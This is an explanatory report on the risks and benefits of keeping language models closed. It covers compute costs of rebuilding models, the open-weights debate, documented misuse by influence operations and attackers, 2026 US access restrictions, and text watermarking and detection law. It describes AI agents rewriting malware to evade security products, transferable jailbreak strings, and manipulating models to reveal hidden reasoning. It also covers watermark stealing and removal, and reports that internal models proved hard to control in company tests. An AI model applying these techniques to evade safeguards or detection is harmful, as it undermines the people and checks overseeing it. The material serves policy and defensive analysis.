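Training GPT-3 used an estimated 1,287 MWh, about four times as much as OPT, partly because it ran on older chips. None of these figures includes salaries or failed experiments. OPT's developers estimated that experiments and other preparatory work roughly doubled the model's carbon footprint.

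### How much computing a rebuild takes

A standard rule estimates the arithmetic in a training run as

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, this gives

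6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ operations

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁷ per second, and finish in about 790,000 seconds, or nine days. A run of 10²⁶ operations, about 300 times as large, would take the same chips almost eight years:

| Training run | On 1,000 chips | On 100,000 chips | Rent at $2 per chip-hour |
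|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 3.2 × 10²³ operations | 9 days | 2 hours | $440,000 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 8 years | 29 days | $140 million |

These times assume that nothing breaks and that 100,000 chips work together as efficiently as 1,000. The first assumption is optimistic, as Meta's OPT run shows. At the run's top speed of 147 trillion operations per second per chip, Meta's 992 chips could have done GPT-3's arithmetic in 25 days. *LLaMA* lists enough chip-hours for OPT to fill 34 days, and Zhang and colleagues describe hardware failures spread over two months.

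Until December 2026, outsiders mostly had to guess how much computing went into current closed models. That month, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the state of the art, had used less than 10²⁶ operations in training. Kaplan (2026) also said that outside estimates had typically been too high. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reported Anthropic's clarification that the figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first. In a reply, the user Vladimir_Nesov lowered an earlier guess of 3 × 10²⁶ operations for the Claude Opus 4 models, but noted that Anthropic's largest models could have used more than Kaplan's figure because it applies only to "most" models.

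Training compute below 10²⁶ operations makes a rebuild look cheaper, but only for someone who knows Anthropic's methods. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If an outsider's methods were a third as efficient, matching a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would take 3 × 10²⁶, or about $420 million in rented computing. An outsider would also need data for the later stages of training, such as human ratings of answers, which developers rarely publish.

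### Why equal scores don't make a copy

A rebuilt model can match the original's benchmark scores and still behave differently. Suppose two models each answer eight out of ten questions correctly. If they have no wrong answers in common, they disagree on four of the ten questions. Even when they choose the same answer, one might give it a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.4. A multiple-choice test scores these the same, but the log-probabilities are −0.11 and −0.92, a large difference for a detector that relies on them. Detection is therefore usually less accurate when it uses a rebuilt model in place of the original.

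OPT and GPT-3 had similar average scores but differed on narrower tests. When asked to classify statements as racist, sexist or neither after seeing examples, OPT had an F1 score of 0.81 and GPT-3 had 0.67. OPT also showed more stereotyped preferences in most of the categories tested. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the Reddit conversations in OPT's training data contributed to both results. They also thought OpenAI's API might have safety controls that the original GPT-3 lacked, so the tests may have measured the effect of those controls as well as the model.

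Earlier research had found that worked examples didn't improve GPT-3's score on a broad test of academic knowledge. Black and colleagues found that examples did help GPT-NeoX and another family of open models, so the earlier result was due to GPT-3, not the test. A researcher using GPT-NeoX in place of GPT-3 would have reached a different conclusion about the value of examples.

Small differences in training data can have large effects. Michaelov and colleagues note that a model's internal state and performance can change abruptly when its developers just add more data from similar sources. An exact rebuild would also have to repeat the developers' mistakes. A bug left some test questions in GPT-3's training data, and Brown and colleagues found it too expensive to retrain the model. Black and colleagues discovered an unintended change to GPT-NeoX's layers when it was too late to restart training,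 though smaller experiments suggested that the change did no harm.

Identical data and code don't guarantee identical models either, because training also depends on the seed, a number that determines the random starting weights and usually the order of the data. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned the same BERT model 100 times on the same data, changing only the seed. The models' accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8% on the standard test of judging whether one sentence follows from another. On pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the second doesn't follow from the first, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

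Those runs all started from one pretrained model, so they show only the effect of randomness in the last stage. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers 50 complete training runs of small Pythia models, with ten seeds for each of five sizes. Apart from a few outliers, the runs developed in much the same way. A rebuild with the original data and recipe would therefore probably resemble the original in its general abilities, but its answers to particular questions could differ. The largest of these models had only 410 million parameters, and repeating the experiment with a leading model would cost far more.

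A copy could come closer if its developers also distilled the original, where the terms of service allow it.

### Fully open models and training disclosure

Researchers who need a model with a known training history can start with a fully open one instead of rebuilding a closed one. GPT-NeoX came close to being fully open in 2022, with public weights, code and training data, and a checkpoint for every 1,000 training steps. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, has gone further with its OLMo models by also publishing the training logs. Outsiders can look up what an OLMo model was trained on, or resume training from a checkpoint with one thing changed.

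Olmo 3, released in November 2025, has up to 32 billion parameters and was trained on nearly 6 trillion tokens. By the rule above, its first stage of training took about 10²⁴ operations, three times as many as GPT-3. The 1,000 chips in the earlier example would need about a month to do this. Fully open models have therefore been trained with more computation than GPT-3, but still with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

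In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average on its capabilities index. In late 2026, the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers and are still some months behind. This gap measures how long open-weight models take to reach a similar overall score, so it doesn't show how closely any of them imitates a particular closed model. It also leaves out the stronger models that companies use only internally.

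Most open-weight developers don't publish their training data, so even an open-weight model that matches a closed one may not show outsiders how to build a similar model. Companies across the industry are also disclosing less. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on the information they publish. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, though the researchers changed some criteria, so the averages aren't strictly comparable. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data and computing power were among the areas companies disclosed least about.

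Anthropic's figure for Claude is a small exception. McCandlish acknowledged a competitive disadvantage in publishing it, but considered the information too important to policy to keep secret. The figure gives an upper limit for most of the year's models without naming them, and leaves out their size, data and the methods that made them efficient.

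## Whether withholding a model reduces misuse

Closed models make detection and research harder for outsiders, which could be justified if keeping them closed prevented serious harm. Developers have argued since GPT-2 that it does. A company can close a model in two ways. It can keep the weights private but sell access to almost anyone, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, or it can restrict who may use the model at all, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did for a time in 2026. The second policy keeps out potential attackers, but also most researchers.

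### The case for withholding

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, give the fullest version of the argument:

1. A company that hosts a model can see how customers use it, filter their requests and close their accounts. Once it publishes the weights, it loses this control.
2. Anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards. Deleting a single line of code turns off the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. Fine-tuning can undo safeguards that developers have trained into a model, and can also add dangerous abilities, though that takes more skill and suitable data.
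3. Using a model costs far less than training one. Seger and colleagues estimate that Meta spent $1.7 million to $3.4 million on training the largest Llama 2, while a 750-word prompt costs at most 6 cents to run.
4. Nobody can recall published weights. A developer can publish a safer version, but people who want the dangerous ability have every reason to keep the old one.
5. The weights of one model can help people attack another. Researchers used open models to find strings of characters that make a model obey harmful requests, and the same strings worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

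The last point also counts against relying on closed models, since it shows that people can get around their safeguards too.

Supporters of release often argue that publishing software usually makes it safer, because more people look for flaws. Seger and colleagues think the comparison fails for advanced AI. Programmers can usually fix a software flaw completely and send out the repair automatically. A model's developers often don't know what causes a dangerous behaviour, their fixes tend to be partial, and they can't make anyone install them. Seger and colleagues call this conclusion tentative and accept that open release has done more good than harm so far. They argue that developers shouldn't release some highly capable future models, "at least not initially".

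### The case for release

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, describe how open weights let researchers examine a model, keep using the same version and run experiments that a company's filters would block. Some social scientists, for example, simulate online behavior, including abusive posts. Hospitals and banks can also run an open model without sending private records to its developer.

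Open weights also spread power more widely, because people who have them can decide for themselves what the model will and won't do, instead of the developer deciding for every customer. Kapoor and colleagues point out, however, that open models are unlikely to reduce the dominance of the few companies that supply chips and computing.

Zellers and colleagues argued in 2019 that defenders need access to a generator to detect its text. They also thought secrecy would stop few attackers, because real-world adversaries could easily train a model like Grover, their news-writing model. Training the largest version cost about $25,000 in computing, and collecting the data cost another $10,000. Zellers and colleagues released their models to researchers.

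Few propagandists could now afford to train a leading model, and commercial detectors do well on closed models without their weights. Both points weaken the argument that withholding a model does little to prevent misuse and makes detection harder.

Manchanda, Boettcher and colleagues (2024), in *The Open-Source Advantage in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, also favour openness. They compare open and closed models on innovation, performance, reproducibility and transparency, but not on misuse, so their argument covers the benefits of release and not the size of the risk.

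Seger and colleagues and Kapoor and colleagues disagree less than their titles suggest. Kapoor and colleagues find too little research to tell how much risk most open models add, and they don't claim that these models are safe. The main disagreement in this debate is over what to do while that evidence is lacking. If a release can't be undone, that is a reason to wait, but waiting has drawbacks too, and the evidence may never be complete.

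### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds to what people could already do:

marginal risk = harm with the release − harm without it

How much withholding a model's weights reduces misuse depends on what an open release is compared with. Suppose, using invented numbers, that criminals defraud 1,000 people a month with existing tools, 1,080 once a company sells access to a new model, and 1,100 if it also publishes the weights. The open release adds 100 victims a month compared with a world without the model, but 20 compared with selling access alone. The second figure is the relevant one for a company already selling access.

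Kapoor and colleagues break the assessment into six steps and apply them to two threats:

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, look for flaws to exploit | People alter pictures of acquaintances or public figures |
| Existing risk | Hackers had automated tools long before language models | Photoshop and face-swapping tools; one Telegram bot produced over 100,000 images |
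| Existing defences | Layered security, patches, rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms take down known images |
| Evidence of marginal risk | No known case of success with an open model | Several real cases; fine-tuned open models let non-experts depict a chosen person |
| Ease of new defences | Defenders can use the same models | Hard, because the models run on a phone or laptop |
| Assumptions | Defenders keep better tools, and the balance doesn't shift sharply | People will keep using old models even if new ones are safer |

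Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add beyond existing technology, to be low for finding software flaws and considerable for sexual images made without consent. Such images are the clearest documented misuse of open weights, though they come from image generators rather than language models. Kapoor and colleagues also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six left out or only partly covered some of the steps needed to assess marginal risk. Those six studies aren't necessarily wrong, but they can't show on their own that open models increased the risk.

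### What OpenAI's monitoring found in 2019

GPT-2's staged release gave OpenAI nine months to look for misuse while smaller versions were public. Solaiman and colleagues divided potential abusers into three groups: people with few skills, programmers who could build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state agencies. The researchers then watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organizing hate movements.

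OpenAI found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 but almost nobody acting on it. It attributed the discussion to press coverage of the February 2019 announcement, and the discussion had died down by mid-May. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. By November, OpenAI had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone was writing code to do it.

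This is reasonable evidence that the smaller models caused little visible harm. It is weaker evidence about states, which don't plan their operations on public forums, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. It also can't show whether withholding the largest version prevented anything. Solaiman and colleagues doubted that secrecy could last, because OpenAI had already described the model and released smaller ones, so motivated people could build their own. They wrote that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy.

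Getting GPT-2 to produce convincing messages reliably still took a lot of human effort, and they also warned that this would encourage someone to build a public API for generating text in bulk. They compared such a service to the app that let ordinary people make face-swapped videos. Seven months later OpenAI launched its own API. Hosting a model gives its owner control over users, but those users no longer need the hardware and skill to run it themselves.

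### Mass-produced text

Propagandists now use hosted models routinely. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI reported two more in October, which Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, summarizes:

| Operation | Model | What it produced | Reach |
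|---|---|---|---|
| Network run by a French advertising agency | Claude | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, on some 70 fake news sites | Little engagement |
| Election-manipulation service aimed at Malaysia | Claude | Posts from about 1,000 fake accounts, a fake news site, false dossiers | No evidence that it reached real communities |
| Pro-Russian radio operation in the Central African Republic | Claude | Daily scripts and posts, forged government documents | FM radio and local news outlets |
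| Fake Russian-run research centre in Latin America | ChatGPT | Fake leaked documents, scripts for audio recordings | Wide enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials |
| Fake Iranian journalists | ChatGPT | Nearly 100 articles, batches of comments | Little for the comments; some outlets had large audiences |

The operations that reached people usually had a radio station or a publication to carry their message. The French network wrote nearly 9,000 articles but didn't gain an audience. OpenAI judged that the two campaigns in its report were much like older ones run without AI, except that ChatGPT had simplified parts of the work. A third campaign, described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), had an elaborate fake institute but relatively small audiences.

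A better text generator may add little to misuse if the hard part is finding readers. Writing quality may not have been the obstacle even in 2019. Researchers at Cornell University chose the most readable articles from three sizes of GPT-2 and asked people how credible the articles were. Articles from the 355-million-parameter model scored about 66%. Those from the two larger models scored around 75%, similar to real *New York Times* articles. In a follow-up, many readers noticed errors and explained them away.

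Hosting the models did help the companies respond. They closed the accounts, and Anthropic gave other companies details that could help them find the rest of each network. Anthropic says it stopped several operations before they built an audience. Claude also refused some requests, including one to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. The operator then switched to stories citing anonymous sources.

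Restrictions on access were easier to get around. OpenAI doesn't offer its models in Russia, so the Russian operators connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. The restriction still cuts off Russian academics who obey it. The fake Iranian journalists published articles from July 2025 to October 2026, so their accounts were closed late.

Text detection is more useful against these campaigns than against a single essay. In 2019, researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing and found that Grover recognised only a small share of the output as machine-written. But Grover almost never flagged human text, so Solaiman and colleagues reasoned that a network with even 1% or 2% of its posts flagged would deserve suspicion. If a detector caught 2% of machine-written articles and wrongly flagged 0.1% of human ones, it would flag 180 of 9,000 articles from a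 fake network and about 9 of 9,000 from a human newsroom.

Investigators can also find these networks without analysing the prose. The French network's sites shared the same hosting, and on one day they published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. Most of its fake accounts were created in the same two months. None of this evidence depends on access to the model. For mass-produced text, keeping the weights private seems to prevent little misuse, but publishing them would probably improve platforms' detection only modestly.

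### Cyberattacks

Identifying machine-written text does little to stop a cyberattack, because a stolen database does the same damage whether a person or a model wrote the code. The important questions are what a model lets attackers do and whether anyone can stop them from using it.

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no successful attack that used an open model to find software flaws automatically. Anthropic's cases from 2026 are much more serious, but the attackers used Claude, a closed model. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware, then rewrote the malware until the products no longer detected it. The group also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

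A criminal group collected over 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering more than 40 organizations, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. Anthropic concludes that lone criminals can now run campaigns that a year earlier would have required many skilled people. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a similar change, with attackers moving from simple prompts to teams of autonomous agents.

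These cases undermine the assumption behind the low rating from 2024, that better models wouldn't help attackers much more than defenders. They also show that hosting a model doesn't always let a company stop misuse in time. Anthropic closed the accounts, but in several cases only after the attackers had taken the data. One attacker used a stolen API key for about three weeks, so the requests came through a legitimate customer's account. A more basic difficulty for monitoring is that defenders also search programs for flaws, and Kapoor and colleagues noted that a company can't easily tell the two uses apart.

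Still, Anthropic could close accounts and investigate records. It has separately analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, which it says were only some of the accounts it banned. The developer of an open-weight model has no equivalent records of what people do on their own machines. Free software for running teams of hacking agents already exists, and an attacker who combined it with a capable open-weight model would not need an account that a developer could close.

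The number of known cases can't show whether attackers misuse hosted or open-weight models more. Companies find misuse of hosted models because they keep logs, and they have a commercial interest in showing that their monitoring works. Investigators usually learn of misuse of an open-weight model only if they recover the attacker's files or the attacker talks about it.

Anthropic found no malicious use of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of unauthorized distillation. It says safeguards greatly reduce Mythos's ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. But the newest versions were available for only part of the period, and for some of the period only selected users had access to Mythos. The result therefore doesn't separate the effect of the safeguards from that of limited access.

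### Biological misuse

Early evidence on biological weapons suggested a low marginal risk. Kapoor et al. cite two 2024 studies, by Mouton et al. and Patwardhan et al., which found that language models didn't significantly improve people's access to the information needed for an attack, compared with the internet alone. Information may not be the main obstacle, since an attacker also has to make and spread the agent.

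Seger and colleagues were more worried. They cite safety tests that found significant potential for biological risk in Claude 2, and a test in which someone used GPT-4 to design a new chemical compound and then ordered it to their home. All these studies concern models from 2023 and early 2024, so they can't establish how risky the models of late 2026 are. Anthropic's 2026 report lists biological misuse among the seven kinds of activity the company disrupted.

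A lack of known catastrophic attacks is weak evidence that releasing a model did not raise the risk of one. If a release doubled the yearly chance of such an attack from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, a decade without one would still be more than 99% likely. OpenAI tried to measure the effect of a release on spam in 2019 by waiting, but nobody could detect this increase that way.

The argument for withholding a model is stronger for biology than for propaganda, even though there are far fewer known cases of biological misuse. A propagandist needs a steady supply of text and an audience, which gives investigators many chances to notice. Someone planning a biological attack might need only a few good answers, and would still have them after the account was banned. Text detectors wouldn't help, because the attacker has no reason to publish what the model wrote.

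### The restrictions of 2026

Concern about cyberattacks led to much tighter limits on access in 2026. Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model after warning that it was very good at finding software flaws, an ability hackers could exploit. In early June, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary system for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release.

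On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic, which had launched both only days earlier and presented Fable 5 as a safer version of Mythos, took them offline. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity*, reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The same day, OpenAI announced that only customers approved by the administration, about 20 of them, could use its new GPT-5.6 Sol.

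Both Anthropic models came back on 1 July, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The consequences for outside researchers follow from who could use each model:

| Date | Restriction | Outside researchers' access |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | Anthropic limits the first Mythos release | Only researchers at selected organizations could test it or collect its text |
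| 12 June | Anthropic takes Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline | None, so any study under way had to stop |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 returns for a small group, while Fable 5 stays offline | Only people in that group could study Mythos 5 |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers | Only through an approved customer, and OpenAI hadn't named any |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores both models | Work on them could resume |

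The order restricted access by nationality, so it would have excluded foreign researchers at American universities even if Anthropic had kept the models online for US citizens. Because of the order, some customers in late June could use the more powerful Mythos 5, but nobody could use the version meant to be safer.

Critics objected to both the procedure and the reasoning. Representative Lori Trahan complained that officials were deciding access company by company, without a law. OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 but said this kind of government process shouldn't become the long-term default. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford who also works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon and found no risk that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't already pose. If he was right, taking Fable offline prevented very little. David Sacks,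 who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, blamed Anthropic for alarming Washington but accepted that there was some truth in its warnings about Mythos.

By November the debate had turned to models that the public had never used. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees doubted that their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Staff were discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might also hold models back, but that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

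Part of the concern was that the models had been hard to control in the companies' own tests, and banning customers doesn't solve that. A purely internal model would also leave most outsiders worse off than the June restrictions did, because they couldn't buy samples to train a detector or repeat any result that the company chose to publish.

### Open-weight rivals and the value of delay

Withholding a model prevents less harm if attackers can download one that is nearly as good, and the best Chinese open-weight models are now only months behind. If a company bans 100 hacking groups and 70 of them can do the same damage with an open-weight model, the ban stops at most 30 groups. The same ban might have stopped nearly all 100 when open models were much weaker.

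Even when a company withholds a model's weights, competitors may be able to copy some of what the model can do by using the service the company sells. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, first seen in July 2026, that manipulated OpenAI's models into revealing their hidden reasoning. OpenAI says this reasoning can help others reproduce a model's abilities.

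A common argument for withholding a model is that even a temporary delay is valuable. Seger and colleagues expect that some models will become safe to release once society is better prepared for them. Meanwhile, they suggest, a developer can offer the model through an API and watch how people use it. If the developer has to keep adding safeguards to control misuse, it probably shouldn't publish the weights, because anyone could then remove those safeguards.

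Replicating a withheld model also gets cheaper over time. Seger and colleagues cite estimates that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020 and that a model of equal ability could have cost $450,000 by September 2022. A developer can decide what to do before others catch up, but it can't choose how long that takes.

For software flaws, the effect of withholding a model depends mostly on who can use it before attackers get an equivalent. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used programs, and an open-weight model with the same ability will appear in six months. If defenders use the new model to fix 100 flaws a month, 400 will remain for attackers to find with the open model. If the developer admits so few defenders that they fix only 20 a month, 880 will remain. If the developer keeps the model internal, all 1,000 will remain unless it finds and reports the flaws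 itself.

The GPT-2 samples that OpenAI published in 2019 let outsiders build and test detectors before anyone could download the full model. If OpenAI had delayed the release without providing samples or access, outsiders would have had much less to work with.

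## What developers can offer without releasing the model

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can still check passages for outsiders and report whether the model generated them. It can also give researchers more access than ordinary customers get.

### Watermarks

Most detectors, including the classifier that OpenAI withdrew in 2023, look for traces that a model leaves by accident. A watermark is a trace that the developer adds on purpose. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues described the best-known design in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023):

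1. Before each token, the software combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to divide the vocabulary at random. A share g of the tokens becomes "green" and the rest become "red".
2. The software adds a fixed bonus to the raw score of every green token.
3. It draws the next token from the adjusted probabilities.

In the soup example, suppose "good" and "ready" are green, "hot" and "cold" are red, and a quarter of the remaining probability belongs to green tokens. A bonus of 2 multiplies a green token's weight by about 7.4. After rescaling, the probability of "good" rises from 0.20 to 0.45 and that of "hot" falls from 0.30 to 0.09.

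The division changes from token to token, so readers see nothing unusual. Anyone with the key can repeat the divisions and count the green tokens. A person who doesn't know the key will pick green tokens about a share g of the time. For a passage of T tokens, the test is

z = (green count − gT) / √(T × g × (1 − g))

If g is 0.25, a person writing 200 tokens would use about 50 green ones, with a standard deviation of 6.1. A passage with 90 green tokens has a z of about 6.5. Fewer than one human passage in a billion would reach that by chance.

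A watermark's false positive rate can be calculated, which is a large advantage over the detectors in earlier sections. Their false positive rates depend on who wrote the human text, and confirming a very low rate takes thousands of examples. With 200 tokens and a threshold of 4, a watermark's false positive rate is below 1 in 10,000 for any writer, as long as the software counts repeated pairs of words only once (a repeated pair has the same colour each time).

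The watermark is weak when one token is much more likely than the rest. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.999, the bonus hardly matters, so code, quotations and lists of facts contain fewer extra green tokens. A passage with 64 green tokens out of 200 has a z of only 2.3, and between 1% and 2% of human passages would score at least as high.

Editing also weakens the watermark. If a student rewrites half of the 200-token passage, the green count falls to about 70 (45 from the model's half and 25 from the student's), and z falls to 3.3. Having another model rewrite the whole passage can remove it altogether.

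### SynthID-Text

The green bonus also changes what the model tends to write, which a company may not want in a commercial product. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text largely avoids this. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe a method that works like a knockout tournament:

1. The software draws several candidates from the model's ordinary probabilities, such as "hot", "good", "cold" and "hot" again.
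2. A secret key and the last few tokens determine a value of 0 or 1 for each candidate.
3. The candidates meet in pairs. The higher value wins, and the software breaks ties at random.
4. The winners get new values and meet again, until one token is left.

If "good" beats the first "hot", "cold" beats the second, and "cold" then beats "good", the model writes "cold". The detector, which has the key, recomputes the values and averages them. Winning tokens tend to have high values, so watermarked text has a higher average than human text.

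The values don't depend on the words themselves, so across all possible keys, each token is chosen as often as it would be without a watermark. Dathathri and colleagues used 30 rounds, which would require drawing about a billion candidates for each token, so the software computes the result directly.

Google tested the method on nearly 20 million Gemini replies, some with the watermark and some without. Users gave both kinds a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at almost the same rates. This is good evidence that the watermark doesn't make replies noticeably worse, but it doesn't show how often the detector recognises a reply after someone has edited it.

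OpenAI was slower to act. In August 2024, Seetharaman and Barnum reported in the *Wall Street Journal* ("There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT. OpenAI Hasn't Released It") that the company had an unreleased text watermark, which was 99.9% effective on long enough passages. OpenAI responded that people could defeat it by translating the text or rewording it with another model, and that it might stigmatise people who use ChatGPT to write in a second language. The company also had a commercial reason to hold it back. In a survey it commissioned, nearly a third of ChatGPT users said they would use the product less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't.

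### Who can check a watermark

Both designs use the same key to add and detect the watermark. Publishing the key lets anyone check a passage without asking permission, but it also lets people remove or forge the watermark. Forgery could be worse than a missed detection, since someone could write a defamatory article and make it look like ChatGPT's work.

Developers therefore tend to keep the key and run the detector themselves. Google opened a SynthID detection website in 2025, initially for selected testers, with a waiting list for journalists and researchers. An outsider who uses such a service has to trust the result, but the developer could make a mistake, or have an interest in the answer if the passage being checked has caused a scandal.

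Keeping a watermark's rules secret also protects it less than it seems to. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) spent under $50 querying a watermarked model and learned enough about the watermark's rules to forge and remove it more than 80% of the time. They attacked designs based on green tokens, so these figures don't carry over directly to SynthID-Text.

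A positive result from a watermark detector shows that a particular company's system probably wrote the passage. A negative result is much less informative, because it could mean that a person wrote the passage, that someone edited out the watermark, or that the text came from another company's model. Researchers could still use positive results to label real documents, which are hard to label any other way, and train ordinary detectors on them.

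Watermark detection largely doesn't work for open-weight models, because the software that draws the tokens adds the watermark, and people who run a model on their own machines can use different software. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained models to produce watermarked text without special software, but further training on ordinary text removed this ability.

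Open weights usually make detection easier because they give an investigator the model's probabilities. Watermarking, however, works better with closed models, since only a closed model's developer can make sure that every reply has a watermark.

### Matching text against stored replies

A developer can also keep a copy of everything its model writes and search the copies when someone submits a passage. This does not require changing the model's output. The search can match similar meaning as well as identical wording, so it can detect many paraphrases.

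A developer can store its model's outputs and check whether a suspect text closely matches any of them. Krishna, Song and colleagues tested this in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023). Their paraphrasing model cut the share of AI-generated texts that DetectGPT caught from 70% to 5%, at a false positive rate of 1%. Searching a database of 15 million stored outputs caught 80% to 97% of paraphrased texts at the same false positive rate.

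A popular product would have far more than 15 million replies to search, and each one adds a chance of a false match. If a human passage had a one-in-a-trillion chance of resembling any particular reply closely enough to count, about 1% of human passages would match at least one of 10 billion stored replies. Common subjects are the most likely to produce false matches, because thousands of students and chatbot replies summarise the same scene of *Macbeth*.

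Privacy is a larger obstacle. The database would contain replies about people's health, work and relationships, and some business customers pay for a service that stores nothing. The developer also has to decide how much a search should reveal. A teacher who gets a "yes" learns that somebody received this text, and adding a date and time would come close to identifying the student.

Only the developer can build the database, so outsiders can't check how complete it is. As with a watermark, the method fails for copies of an open-weight model that people run themselves.

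### What the law requires for text

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. The marking must be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other systems, as far as technically feasible. The rule exempts systems that only help with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user wrote, so a student essay polished with AI may not need a mark.

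The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026. That second date has only just passed, so there has been little time to see how well the marks work on ordinary text. Breaking the rule can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

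The Act doesn't name a method. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, fills in the details for companies that choose to sign it:

- Free-form text longer than 200 tokens needs a watermark, even though it may be less reliable than in very long text. Plain text can't contain a separate label, as an image file can, so the watermark is enough.
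- Storing replies or digital fingerprints of them is optional, and doesn't satisfy the law by itself.
- Companies must provide a way to check for their marks. Independent researchers, educational institutions, journalists and several other groups get unlimited free checks.
- A company may limit the text detector to verified experts, including independent researchers, until more reliable methods exist.
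- Detectors that work without a mark, such as those in earlier sections, are optional, because the experts didn't consider them mature enough to meet the legal standard.

The Code allows access to be limited to expert users. These include educational organisations, but a parent or student who wants to challenge an accusation may not be able to run the check. The Code does require that users be able to download a digitally signed copy of a result, which would at least let a student confirm what the school had received.

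If a company that signs replaces its detector, the new one must also detect text that the old system marked. If the company stops offering a detector it developed and doesn't replace it, it must give that detector to the authorities. Researchers who want to repeat a study on a retired model have no comparable guarantee.

Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) notes that signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They could, for example, route requests through a common interface or run a shared detector. A teacher would then no longer have to submit the same essay to each company.

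By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, had signed the part of the Code for providers, according to the European Commission (2026). The list doesn't include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Alibaba, which publish some of the best-known open-weight models. A company that hasn't signed must still obey the law if it offers a system in the EU, but neither the law nor the Code can stop a user from running downloaded weights without a watermark.

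California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, after the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) postponed it from January. It also requires free detection tools, but not for text. TechInformed explained in August that the Act defines generative systems to include text generators, but its duties apply only to images, video and audio.

California amended the Act on 30 September, with immediate effect. The amendment removed the original threshold, which limited the Act to systems with more than a million monthly users, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). This brings in many smaller companies but doesn't itself extend the duties to text, so the European rule is the relevant one for text.

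### Structured access

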